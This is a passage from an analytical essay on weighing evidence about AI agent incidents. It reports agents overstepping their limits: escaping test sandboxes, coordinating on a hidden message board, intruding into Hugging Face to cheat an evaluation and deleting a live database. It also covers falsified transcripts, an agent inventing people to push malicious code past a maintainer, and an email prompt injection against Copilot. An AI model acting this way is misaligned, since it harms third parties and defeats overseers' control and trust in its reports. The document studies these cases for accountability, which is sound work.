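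Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its response to the attack. It also told OpenAI that it had found the same outside account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation. This is the best evidence about who was responsible, because the two organisations had gathered their records separately and for different reasons, and the same credentials and account are very unlikely to appear in both by coincidence.

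On 27 July Hugo Larcher, Adrien Carreira and colleagues at Hugging Face published a much fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* notes that it gives times to the minute, from the first action on 9 July to the last on 13 July. In a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the team describes recovering about 17,600 actions from logs the agent had left on an outside computing service, then matching them with Hugging Face's own platform logs.

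The timeline is strong independent evidence of what happened inside Hugging Face, because neither set of logs came from OpenAI. It is weaker evidence of how the agents got there, because Larcher and colleagues refer readers to OpenAI's blog post for that stage. OpenAI also contributed to their post-mortem.

Two other companies could each check a small part of the story. One is JFrog, which makes Artifactory, the software that OpenAI used to supply its agents with code packages. The agents exploited Artifactory to reach the internet. Willison (2026) found that JFrog's release notes listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. JFrog can examine its own code, so the notes corroborate the claim that the flaws existed, but they don't show that the agents used them in July.

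Modal, a cloud computing company, hosted the sandbox that the agents used as a launchpad. Its chief technology officer told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Modal's platform "was not compromised in any way" and that a customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet. OpenAI quotes nearly the same assurance from Modal in its technical report. A grader should count the assurance once, because both versions come from Modal. The claim about the entry point has better support, since OpenAI's investigation also found that it required no login.

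Most of the earlier history comes from OpenAI alone. According to its technical report, on 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began using Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the software to reach the internet, and around the same time an internal team saw some of this activity. On 27 June, after another alert, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI's account of these missed warnings is credible because it embarrasses the company, but no other source has corroborated it.

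### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI also let in three outside investigators. Two were staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of the unreleased model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

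These counts considerably changed the estimate of how many agents were involved. Earlier accounts had pointed to one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face could see thousands of actions in its logs but probably had no reliable way to tell how many agents had taken them.

The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. They had planned to spend two days at its offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. They received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, which the investigators estimated was worth about $400,000.

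They had no access to the unreleased model, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for more data and often got it.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI suggested the question about ExploitGym. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how far the security breach went, and how well OpenAI had responded.

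The investigators were free to describe the scope and conditions of their work in general terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. They state at the top that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One marked redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the unreleased model. The investigators also made corrections and changed emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on a draft.

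Wijk and colleagues tested the data as far as they could. OpenAI had assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by looking for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to pick out the attackers. For the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates of the first batch, found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could see a bit over 90 per cent of it.

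This is a good test for missing transcripts, but both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI, so an agent missing from both would have gone unnoticed. The agents had also tampered with some of the records. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified results, apparently all from small experiments, and the investigators could not rule out subtler changes.

The investigators' analysis also depended on OpenAI. There was far too much material for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception, but they doubt that they would have detected it.

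On the three questions, the investigation had no data of its own, its analysts were independent but relied on the developer's model, and they could publish within limits. It comes closest to the second row of the table of probabilities, a separate analyst with the same logs, and its analysts acknowledged that they were not flawless.

### Which claims have independent support

Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's data throughout, so their work can strengthen a claim in the table below without corroborating it.

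| Claim | Hugging Face's own data | OpenAI's own data | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July | Platform logs | Agents' transcripts and stored files | Corroborated |
| OpenAI's agents were responsible | The outside account and OpenAI's server name in its records | Transcripts and recovered credentials | Corroborated |
| The intruder reached internal datasets and credentials | Platform logs | Transcripts and recovered credentials | Corroborated |
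| The unreleased model did most of it | None | Transcripts | Uncorroborated |
| About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack | A record of actions, without a count of agents | Message board and transcripts | Uncorroborated |
| The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data | None | Internal logs | Uncorroborated |

The grade for the number of agents may seem harsh, because outsiders have examined that number more closely than almost any other figure in the case. Anyone recording the grade should note this scrutiny next to it. The claim about customer data has the same grade but much less support, because the extent of the breach was outside the investigators' remit.

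OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate its key findings. CrowdStrike has its own analysts, but it was helping OpenAI's lawyers, and OpenAI itself reports the validation. A grader should treat the validation as part of OpenAI's account.

Later reports that repeat the figures do not corroborate them. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite the investigation for the 1,200 and the 700. OpenAI's technical report came out on the same day as the investigators' and drew on their work, so agreement between the two would not be a second confirmation. Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had failed to preserve about 10 per cent of the agents' logs. That figure probably comes from the investigators' estimate that they could see a bit over 90 per cent of the activity. They attributed the gap partly to routine resets of the agents' environments.

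### Evidence the developer did not control

In September 2026 Cable and colleagues at Transluce, an independent research laboratory, looked for traces of OpenAI's agents on the open web. They used public scan records, which OpenAI did not control. Their main finding, as Lemieux and Abouzeid summarise it, was that as early as March, agents with ordinary data-retrieval tasks had begun probing public data providers for vulnerabilities when normal methods failed.

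Until then, the earliest known activity dated from May. The chronology in OpenAI's technical report begins on 8 May, with an agent that could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet and tried to reach them through Artifactory. Semafor's *OpenAI implicated in another hack* (2026) describes an alleged hack of a German website by OpenAI agents, also in May. Transluce's result put the start about two months earlier. This is consistent with OpenAI's report, which covers the background to a single incident and doesn't claim to list every earlier case.

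The study does well on all three questions, but outside evidence is weak on matters that a developer's logs record well. A public record can show that someone sent a suspicious request to a website on a certain day, but usually not who sent it. Outsiders have to infer the sender from clues such as the content and timing of the requests and their resemblance to behaviour the developer has already acknowledged. Many such clues together can be persuasive, though another company's agents or a person with a script might leave similar traces. Outsiders can also learn little from these clues about the agent's instructions, or about how many other agents met the same obstacle and stopped.

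The two kinds of evidence therefore complement each other. OpenAI could search its logs for the March requests, and a match would corroborate Transluce's attribution, much as the shared credentials did for Hugging Face. For now, the May episodes in OpenAI's report offer indirect support, because there too agents with ordinary tasks couldn't get a file and looked for a workaround.

Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) cites six independent investigations that together found OpenAI agents using more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communication. How much weight to give the number six depends on where the teams got their data. If they all searched the same public archive, they would have separate analysts but shared data. They would be much closer to fully independent if they had records from different websites.

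An investigator who does not involve the developer until publication avoids its influence, but also loses the chance to have it point out mistakes beforehand. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* (2026) reports that researchers gave Reuters their findings about the German website before releasing them. OpenAI replied that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen.

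### Access on the developer's terms

Several critics doubt that an investigation can be independent if the developer decides what the investigators see. Fortune asked why OpenAI had allowed only six days and excluded the agents' earlier attempts to break out of their test environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where one reader accused OpenAI of imposing extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a neutral party to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a crash.

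Some evidence supports the complaint about credit. US Congressman Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August, referring him to published material, including the METR and Redwood report. Casar wrote back that the reply was insufficient because it did not include the logs.

The main reply is that the agents' transcripts exist only at OpenAI, and without them nobody outside the company could have counted the agents or read their reasoning. Even Hugging Face, which had excellent logs, could not identify the model. Waiting for full access might have meant learning much less, or learning it much later. METR thinks a fuller investigation should also trace misbehaviour to its causes in training. The Decoder reports that METR expects this to take weeks or months and sees narrower early investigations as a way to establish the basic facts sooner.

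The content of the report is also evidence against OpenAI having controlled it. Wijk and colleagues described hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack and falsified results in OpenAI's own records, which a company would be unlikely to choose to publicise. The terms did not prevent strong opinions either. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

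The objection is stronger for what the report omits. A developer that controls the scope can keep investigators away from the most damaging questions without falsifying anything. Readers can be fairly confident in what Wijk and colleagues found between 7 and 13 July, the week from which nearly all their data came. But the report doesn't cover OpenAI's response or how the behaviour originated in training, and readers can't infer anything from those omissions.

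Without placing any more trust in the developer, outsiders could test whether its transcripts are complete by comparing them with the victim's logs. If an action in Hugging Face's timeline had no counterpart in the transcripts, investigators would know that something was missing. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched some of their evidence in July, but a systematic comparison by outsiders would be a much better test.

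### Embedded evaluators

Another proposal is to have outsiders in place before anything goes wrong. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much as an employee would, usually in its offices. Nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already have on-site inspections.

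AI developers have hosted two such assessments, both short and narrow. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The second was the OpenAI investigation.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised to give independent evaluators the access of an employee. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no similar commitment. Charnock and colleagues say Anthropic committed to an ongoing arrangement, but they don't say this of OpenAI. Their paper lists no assessment under either promise, so both are still statements of intent.

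Embedded evaluators would still rely on the developer's data. But if they were there continuously, they could see records as the systems produced them, before anyone knew which would be embarrassing. That would make it harder for a developer to select what the evaluators see after an incident. Being there continuously would also have helped in the OpenAI case, where the investigators spent some of their limited time finding out what their data contained.

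The evaluators' freedom to publish would depend on the contract. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that were only unfavourable, and the evaluators would disclose whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would have to give the evaluators a reason for refusing any request for information. These terms would address most of the complaints about the OpenAI investigation, but a developer that offers access voluntarily can withdraw it.

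Charnock and colleagues point to SB 315 in Illinois, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance with the law. Developers would still choose their own auditors, but they could no longer go without one.

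## Qualified findings, which hold only under stated conditions

Even a corroborated claim can need a qualification, meaning a condition whose removal would make the claim false or unsupported. "Water boils at 100°C at sea-level pressure" is a qualified claim because, without "at sea-level pressure", it would be false on a mountain.

A qualified claim can be certain within its limits, like the full sentence about water. "The agent probably deleted the file" is doubtful but has no condition attached. More evidence about the same event, such as a set of logs, can remove doubt, but a qualification stays in place until someone finds out what happens when the condition doesn't hold.

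Many details of a test, such as the fact that AISI's evaluation of July 2026 began on a Saturday, are not qualifications because nobody expects them to affect the agents' behaviour. The agents' internet access is a qualification because without it they could not have contacted outsiders unless they had first broken out of the test environment, so the claim that they would do so might well be false. The missing safeguards are a qualification for a weaker reason. Every run took place with them switched off, so a claim about agents with safeguards would be unsupported, although it might be true.

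### Test conditions

AISI's *Incident Report* covers events from 25 to 28 July 2026. Agents had to break into a cyber range, a simulated computer network, and find a protected piece of data. To compare an existing range with a new one, AISI ran seven models across the two, with 122 runs in total. It gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity in the public versions.

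AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them across its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer, a real person, refused.

Ten of 122 is 8.2 per cent. Another 122 runs would probably have given a somewhat different figure, and a confidence interval indicates how different. The Wilson interval, a common choice for small counts, contains every underlying rate *p* that satisfies this condition:

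|0.082 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 122)

The 95 per cent interval is the range of *p* for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. It runs from about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent.

The interval applies only to further runs of the same evaluation, with the same two ranges, prompts, settings and mix of models. It does not estimate how often customers' agents misbehave, and adding more runs of the same kind would not change that.

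The mix of models matters a great deal. The table breaks down AISI's totals. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine of the ten runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share (per cent) | 95 per cent Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9 | 11.4 to 35.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9 | 0.5 to 14.5 |
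| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 8.0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2 | 4.5 to 14.4 |

If AISI had run each model equally often and each model's rate had stayed the same, the overall share would have been about 3.4 per cent. For Mythos 5 alone, the relevant figure is 21 per cent, which has a much wider interval.

All these intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that runs don't affect one another. AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and materials that later agents used. In a 4 August post, OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused an access token left by another laboratory's agent. The one bad run in GPT-5.6 Sol's row might therefore have gone differently if Mythos 5 had not been in the same evaluation.

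The 19 actions are even less suitable for calculating a rate, since most of them came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Still, a count of runs that includes the uneventful ones is rare. Lemieux and Abouzeid found no such count in any other incident record they studied.

### Realised and demonstrated harm

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak private data. Kumar and colleagues record the Replit case as realised harm because data was lost, and the Copilot case as demonstrated harm because they found no documented harm to a customer.

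The paper on Copilot had "real-world exploit" in its title. The product was real, but under the rule that Kumar and colleagues use, harm is realised only if a real party suffers a real consequence. A properly qualified claim would be that an email could make Copilot leak data, in a demonstration with no known victim. The claim should also state that the leak took place while the user was asking Copilot for something, even though the user didn't have to click on anything in the email. A reader who saw only "no click required" might think that data could leak overnight from an idle account.

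These two cases also show how qualification differs from doubt. The word "reportedly" leaves some doubt about what the Replit agent did, but the harm in that claim is not hypothetical. The success of the Copilot attack is less doubtful because researchers carried it out, but unlike the Replit claim, that finding holds only under stated conditions.

Harm that has only been demonstrated may be as serious as harm with a known victim. A flaw in a widely used office product could expose far more people than the loss of one database. The lack of a known victim is also weak evidence that there was none, since stolen data may leave few traces. If a later attack harmed someone, Kumar and colleagues would still record the original case as a demonstration. They would give the attack a separate record, provided it had its own source and raised its own question about harm.

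AISI's case falls between the two. The agents targeted real people on the live internet, but AISI has identified no resulting harm. The registry's rule covers this because it allows a real attempt to be unrealised. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* is less consistent. Its description notes that no real-world harm was identified, but its data fields list software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as parties that the AI systems allegedly harmed. Anyone counting victims from those fields would include all three groups.

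### Thin documentation

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and contained 44 of them in June 2026. METR rates each case on separate scales for *overreach* (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and *deception* (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions).

Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it gets round routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then scores each incident within its tier, based on how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing (for overreach) or how hard the behaviour would have been to discover reliably (for deception).

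The incidents come from three places:

- 18 from METR's own tests of models' capabilities, chosen as the most interesting from a quick review of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating
- 24 from public documents, of which 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post
- two that companies shared anonymously.

METR warns that the public accounts often contain very little information, which makes them harder to grade and interpret. This mainly limits which claims an account can support. Suppose a system card reports in two sentences that an agent used a password it had found in a file. The report may be excellent evidence that the agent used the password, but it is hardly any evidence that the agent *knowingly* exceeded its scope, because the reader doesn't know what the instructions were. A grader should therefore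 record the narrower claim and note that it rests on a short summary by the developer. Rerunning the test wouldn't remove this qualification, but publishing the transcript might.

METR publishes transcripts from its own tests, so readers can compare the ratings of those incidents with the evidence. For incidents from system cards, readers have only what the developer released. Seven of the system-card incidents involve Opus 4.7, the model that scored them, which is another reason to want the full transcripts.

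METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 incidents, because none involved an agent that effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from its logs. This finding applies only to incidents that somebody noticed and described. An agent that had successfully erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the collection, and METR acknowledges that it can't rule out far more severe cases that companies missed or kept to themselves.

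### Instructions

Some of the prompts in AISI's evaluation contained an error that led the agent to wrongly conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. It also hadn't specifically instructed the agents to avoid deceiving people. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and named several systems as out of scope, but didn't explain what they were allowed to do with their internet access.

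The faulty prompts can't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. But AISI's summary doesn't compare the rates with faulty and correct prompts, so it's unclear how much more common the error made the behaviour.

A later experiment, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of how much instructions matter by revisiting the attack on the open-source project. Mythos 5 had been working from a summary of its earlier progress. The AISI researchers took that summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access.

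With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack or prepared to continue it in all 25 samples. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 (Wilson interval about 4 to 30 per cent).

Telling the model about the maintainer had no visible effect on what it did, but a direct prohibition stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. The lack of a prohibition therefore probably explains much, but not all, of what happened in July. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such instructions usually appear in the prompt rather than in a summary of earlier work, and a prohibition in the usual place might have been more effective. AISI was also investigating an incident that its own prompts had contributed to. It is sharing the transcripts with METR for independent review.

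Anthropic explains that in the incidents it disclosed, the models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Lemieux and Abouzeid add that none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. OpenAI describes a similar case at Irregular, a company that tests its models. The agents believed the same false assurance, and the name of a fictional target happened to match a real web domain. A model that attacks the real site in such a case is at least partly following its prompt. By contrast, AISI's prompt, as far as its account shows, contained no instruction to invent people.

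AISI's agents lacked a prohibition and Anthropic's had false information, so "the prompt was flawed" is too vague to serve as a qualification. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that compared the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, warns that conflating them will lead organisations to fix the wrong things.

### How a condition drops out

Many people learned about AISI's finding from press coverage that left out some of its conditions. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic model implicated in new security breaches during tests* correctly reported the number of runs and actions and explained that AISI had permitted internet access. But it didn't mention that AISI had switched off the classifiers or that some of the prompts were faulty.

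Reuters also wrote that, according to OpenAI, both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions involved using the internet in ways the prompt had forbidden. In the current version of OpenAI's post, the agents "were not explicitly told" how they could use the internet. The list of out-of-scope systems may have caused the confusion. Reuters described a lack of instructions as a prohibition, which makes the agent look more disobedient than OpenAI's account supports.

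Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* mentions disabled classifiers only in connection with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a reader could easily conclude that Mythos 5 took its 17 actions with its safeguards on. Mint's wording closely follows AISI's paragraph counting the 19 actions, and that paragraph also mentions disabled classifiers only for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two paragraphs later, AISI explains that it had switched off the developers' classifiers for the evaluation in general. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) later confirmed that Mythos 5 had also run without cyber safeguards.

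| Account | Internet access deliberately on | Classifiers off | Some prompts faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Yes | Yes, for all models | Yes |
| Reuters | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Mint | Not mentioned | For GPT-5.6 Sol only | Not mentioned |
| AI Incident Database, description | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Even a short account has room for the test settings. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* states both the internet access and the disabled filters in one sentence, and Willison's short post mentions the filters and links to AISI's report. The AI Incident Database lists that report among its sources, so its editors could have added the settings to their description.

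Reuters' counts are true even without the missing condition, because they describe runs that took place. However, readers can draw the wrong conclusion if they generalise from them. Reuters connected the incident to the agents that companies are marketing "as the future of business", but the public versions of these models normally have their classifiers on.

The omission matters less for claims about the model itself. Reuters quoted Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that studies AI's capabilities and dangers, who took the deception as a sign that Anthropic understands its models less well than it thinks. Classifiers can block dangerous activity, but switching them off doesn't give a model a reason to invent people. Yoon's inference therefore depends much more on what was in the prompt than on whether the classifiers were on.

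### Whether qualifications can explain an incident away

A developer could keep adding accurate conditions to AISI's finding: the internet was on, the filters were off, some of the prompts were wrong, the task was hard, nobody had prohibited deception, and one model accounted for nearly all of the behavior. Together, these might suggest that AISI learned only what happens in one peculiar test. This is a serious objection to having a qualified grade at all, because a company whose model has misbehaved can nearly always find something unusual about the circumstances.

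Anyone who qualifies a finding must cite the evidence for the qualification and identify the claim it narrows. This rule prevents most of the abuse. Applying it to AISI's case gives the following results.

| Qualification | Evidence for it | Claim it narrows | Claim it doesn't affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access was on | AISI's account, and statements by both developers | Agents under test often reach outsiders | An agent with internet access used it to try to deceive a stranger |
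| Classifiers were off | AISI's account, and statements by both developers | Customers can expect similar behaviour | Mythos 5 will attempt such things when no filter stops it |
| Some prompts were faulty | AISI's review of the runs | The agents had no encouragement to go out of scope | Agents with adequate instructions sometimes did it too |
| Nobody had prohibited deception | AISI's account, and the simulated prohibition that stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 samples | The agents disobeyed a direct order | Mythos 5 used deception that nobody had asked for |

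The rule would exclude the claim that agents do such things only in tests. AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity elsewhere, but that doesn't show that it never occurs. METR believes most of the 24 incidents it took from public documents happened in real use, although its collection also includes milder behaviour than AISI's.

The rule also separates "people have seen this only with the classifiers off" from "this happened because the classifiers were off". Evidence about the settings is enough to support the narrower statement. The causal statement requires a comparison with runs that had the classifiers on, and this evaluation included no such runs. A developer that wants the stronger qualification could run the comparison in a simulation.

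The evidence for some qualifications is too weak to settle the matter. Mythos 5's reasoning often described the maintainer as simulated, which might narrow the claim that it knowingly deceived a real person. Lowenstein Sandler notes that AISI at first had only summaries of the models' reasoning, which may be less faithful than the full version. Järviniemi and colleagues had the full version and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for calling the maintainer simulated, such as the project containing a file meant for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers use. After about four clarifications, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it still carried on when it resumed the task. A record should include the model's statements as evidence for this qualification and the researchers' findings as evidence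 against it.

Even with this rule, someone could add well-supported conditions until a general claim covered only a single event, but that event would still have happened. An AI agent invented people to pressure a stranger into accepting malicious code, without being told to deceive anyone. A volunteer who reviews code for an open-source project has reason to care about that even if nobody can say how often it will happen.

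## Contested findings and how to record a dispute

The party that made a claim may willingly accept a qualification to it, but in a contest the parties disagree about whether the claim is true. The challenger has to offer evidence or a rival explanation.

A rival explanation can be enough to contest a finding, even without new evidence about the event. Suppose logs show that an account deleted a file, and a company blames the AI agent that was using the account. Pointing out that three employees also had the password would contest the attribution. Objecting only that the company hasn't proved its case would not, because a claim that lacks proof is uncorroborated rather than contested.

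### Whether a bare denial is enough

The main argument for accepting a bare denial is fairness. Many accusations come with no evidence either, so it seems odd to demand more from the accused than from the accuser. The accused may also have evidence it can't publish. For example, a hospital can't release a patient's records to rebut a story about its diagnostic software.

The argument against giving a denial much weight is that an interested party would probably deny the claim whether or not it was true. Suppose a reader puts the probability of an incident at 0.6, or odds of 1.5, and the company involved denies all false allegations and 95 per cent of true ones. Its denial multiplies the odds by 0.95, which lowers the probability only to 0.59. But if a false denial could lead to prosecution, the company might deny only half of the true allegations and stay silent about the rest. A denial would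 then lower the probability to about 0.43.

A statement under oath should therefore count as evidence, but a press office's rejection of "these baseless claims" should not. In fairness to the accused, the denial and its date can still be recorded beside the claim without changing the grade. This rule does little to help an unsupported accusation, which is already labeled "uncorroborated".

### Disputes over what the AI did

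In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

Outside security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that defenders can look for in their own logs. Without them, other organisations had little chance of checking Anthropic's claim. This objection alone would leave the claim uncorroborated, but some researchers also offered a rival account, in which Claude resembled the automated attack tools that hackers have used for decades.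 Anthropic had given this account some support by acknowledging that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data.

The dispute is about the extent of the AI's role, which depends partly on what one counts. If Claude issues 900 of 1,000 commands while a person picks the targets and decides what to steal, it has done 90 per cent of the work by one measure but made none of the main decisions. Independent confirmation would have to come from a target's logs or from a security firm that had watched the same attackers. The logs would show how fast the commands arrived, but not how many a person had ordered. Probably only Anthropic and the attackers have records of that.

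The blog post attacking a matplotlib maintainer in February 2026 raises the question of whether to attribute it to an AI agent or its operator. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run their own AI agents, and at first nobody knew who the operator was. The operator could have written the post, ordered it or known nothing about it.

The operator later came forward, still anonymously, and claimed not to have told the agent what to write or reviewed the post. The operator also shared the agent's standing instructions, which encouraged it to hold strong opinions and push back. This established that someone was running the agent and gave the first direct account of what that person had asked for. But operators have an interest in blaming their agents, and anonymous ones risk little by lying. Lemieux and Abouzeid say they rated the attribution low because the operator had come forward.

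The instructions also make it harder to say what "autonomous" means here. If the agent turned hostile because its operator had encouraged it to push back, it was partly following instructions, even though nobody had ordered the post. Complete session logs, with timestamps matching the public record on the code-sharing site GitHub, would settle who wrote the post but not whether it counts as autonomous.

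### Disputes over cause

Amazon and the press disagree about an outage involving Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) summarises both accounts. According to press reports, engineers allowed Kiro to try to "delete and recreate" the environment behind Cost Explorer, which shows cloud customers their spending, and a 13-hour disruption followed. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls rather than AI.

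Both explanations could be true, because an agent can delete an environment only if its permissions allow it. Amazon's configuration records could confirm or refute its explanation, so it is more than a bare denial. The remaining dispute is over what would have happened without Kiro. An engineer with the same access could have caused the same outage, but that doesn't show one probably would have. It would help to know whether Kiro proposed the deletion itself, and whether engineers facing the same fault usually chose a less drastic repair.

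The answer may not matter for AIID's count, because Atherton and McGregor normally exclude service outages, however widespread, unless someone documents a serious consequence such as interrupted emergency care or a large financial loss. It would matter much more to a researcher studying how agents use their permissions. In their audit of AI systems that wrongly reported success, Ng and colleagues suggest a way to handle such cases. They keep one disputed case separate from 31 uncontested ones, so readers can see whether any conclusion depends on it.

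The parties to the Raine lawsuit agree that the harm occurred but dispute its cause. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and drawn him away from his family. In its November answer to the court, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that his suicidal thoughts had begun long before he used it.

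Defendants in California can often answer a complaint with a general denial, which disputes every allegation without giving reasons. OpenAI's answer went further, so the claim about cause is contested. Both sides rely on the same chat logs. The parents quoted passages in their complaint, while OpenAI filed transcripts under seal, so the public can't compare the two selections. Complete logs could show what ChatGPT wrote, but not what Raine would have done without it.

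No court had ruled on the cause when OpenAI filed its answer, so a record should list the date of that filing with the grade. If a court later reached a verdict, the record could cite it as a formal finding. A settlement without an admission would end the lawsuit, but the claim would still be contested.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but accounts of their aim differ. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) explained the break-in as an attempt to cheat on a test by stealing the answers. HiddenLayer, a security company, notes that Hugging Face and OpenAI both describe an attempt to cheat the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were cheating but conclude that their main aim was to learn how the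 automated scorer worked.

| Party | What the agents wanted | Evidence it had | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Reference solutions they thought it hosted | Its platform logs, and agents' logs recovered from an outside service | 27 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Solutions to the test | Transcripts from the evaluation and from earlier training | 26 August 2026 |
| Wijk and colleagues | Mainly information about the scorer | Message board and about 1,300 transcripts, all supplied by OpenAI | 26 August 2026 |

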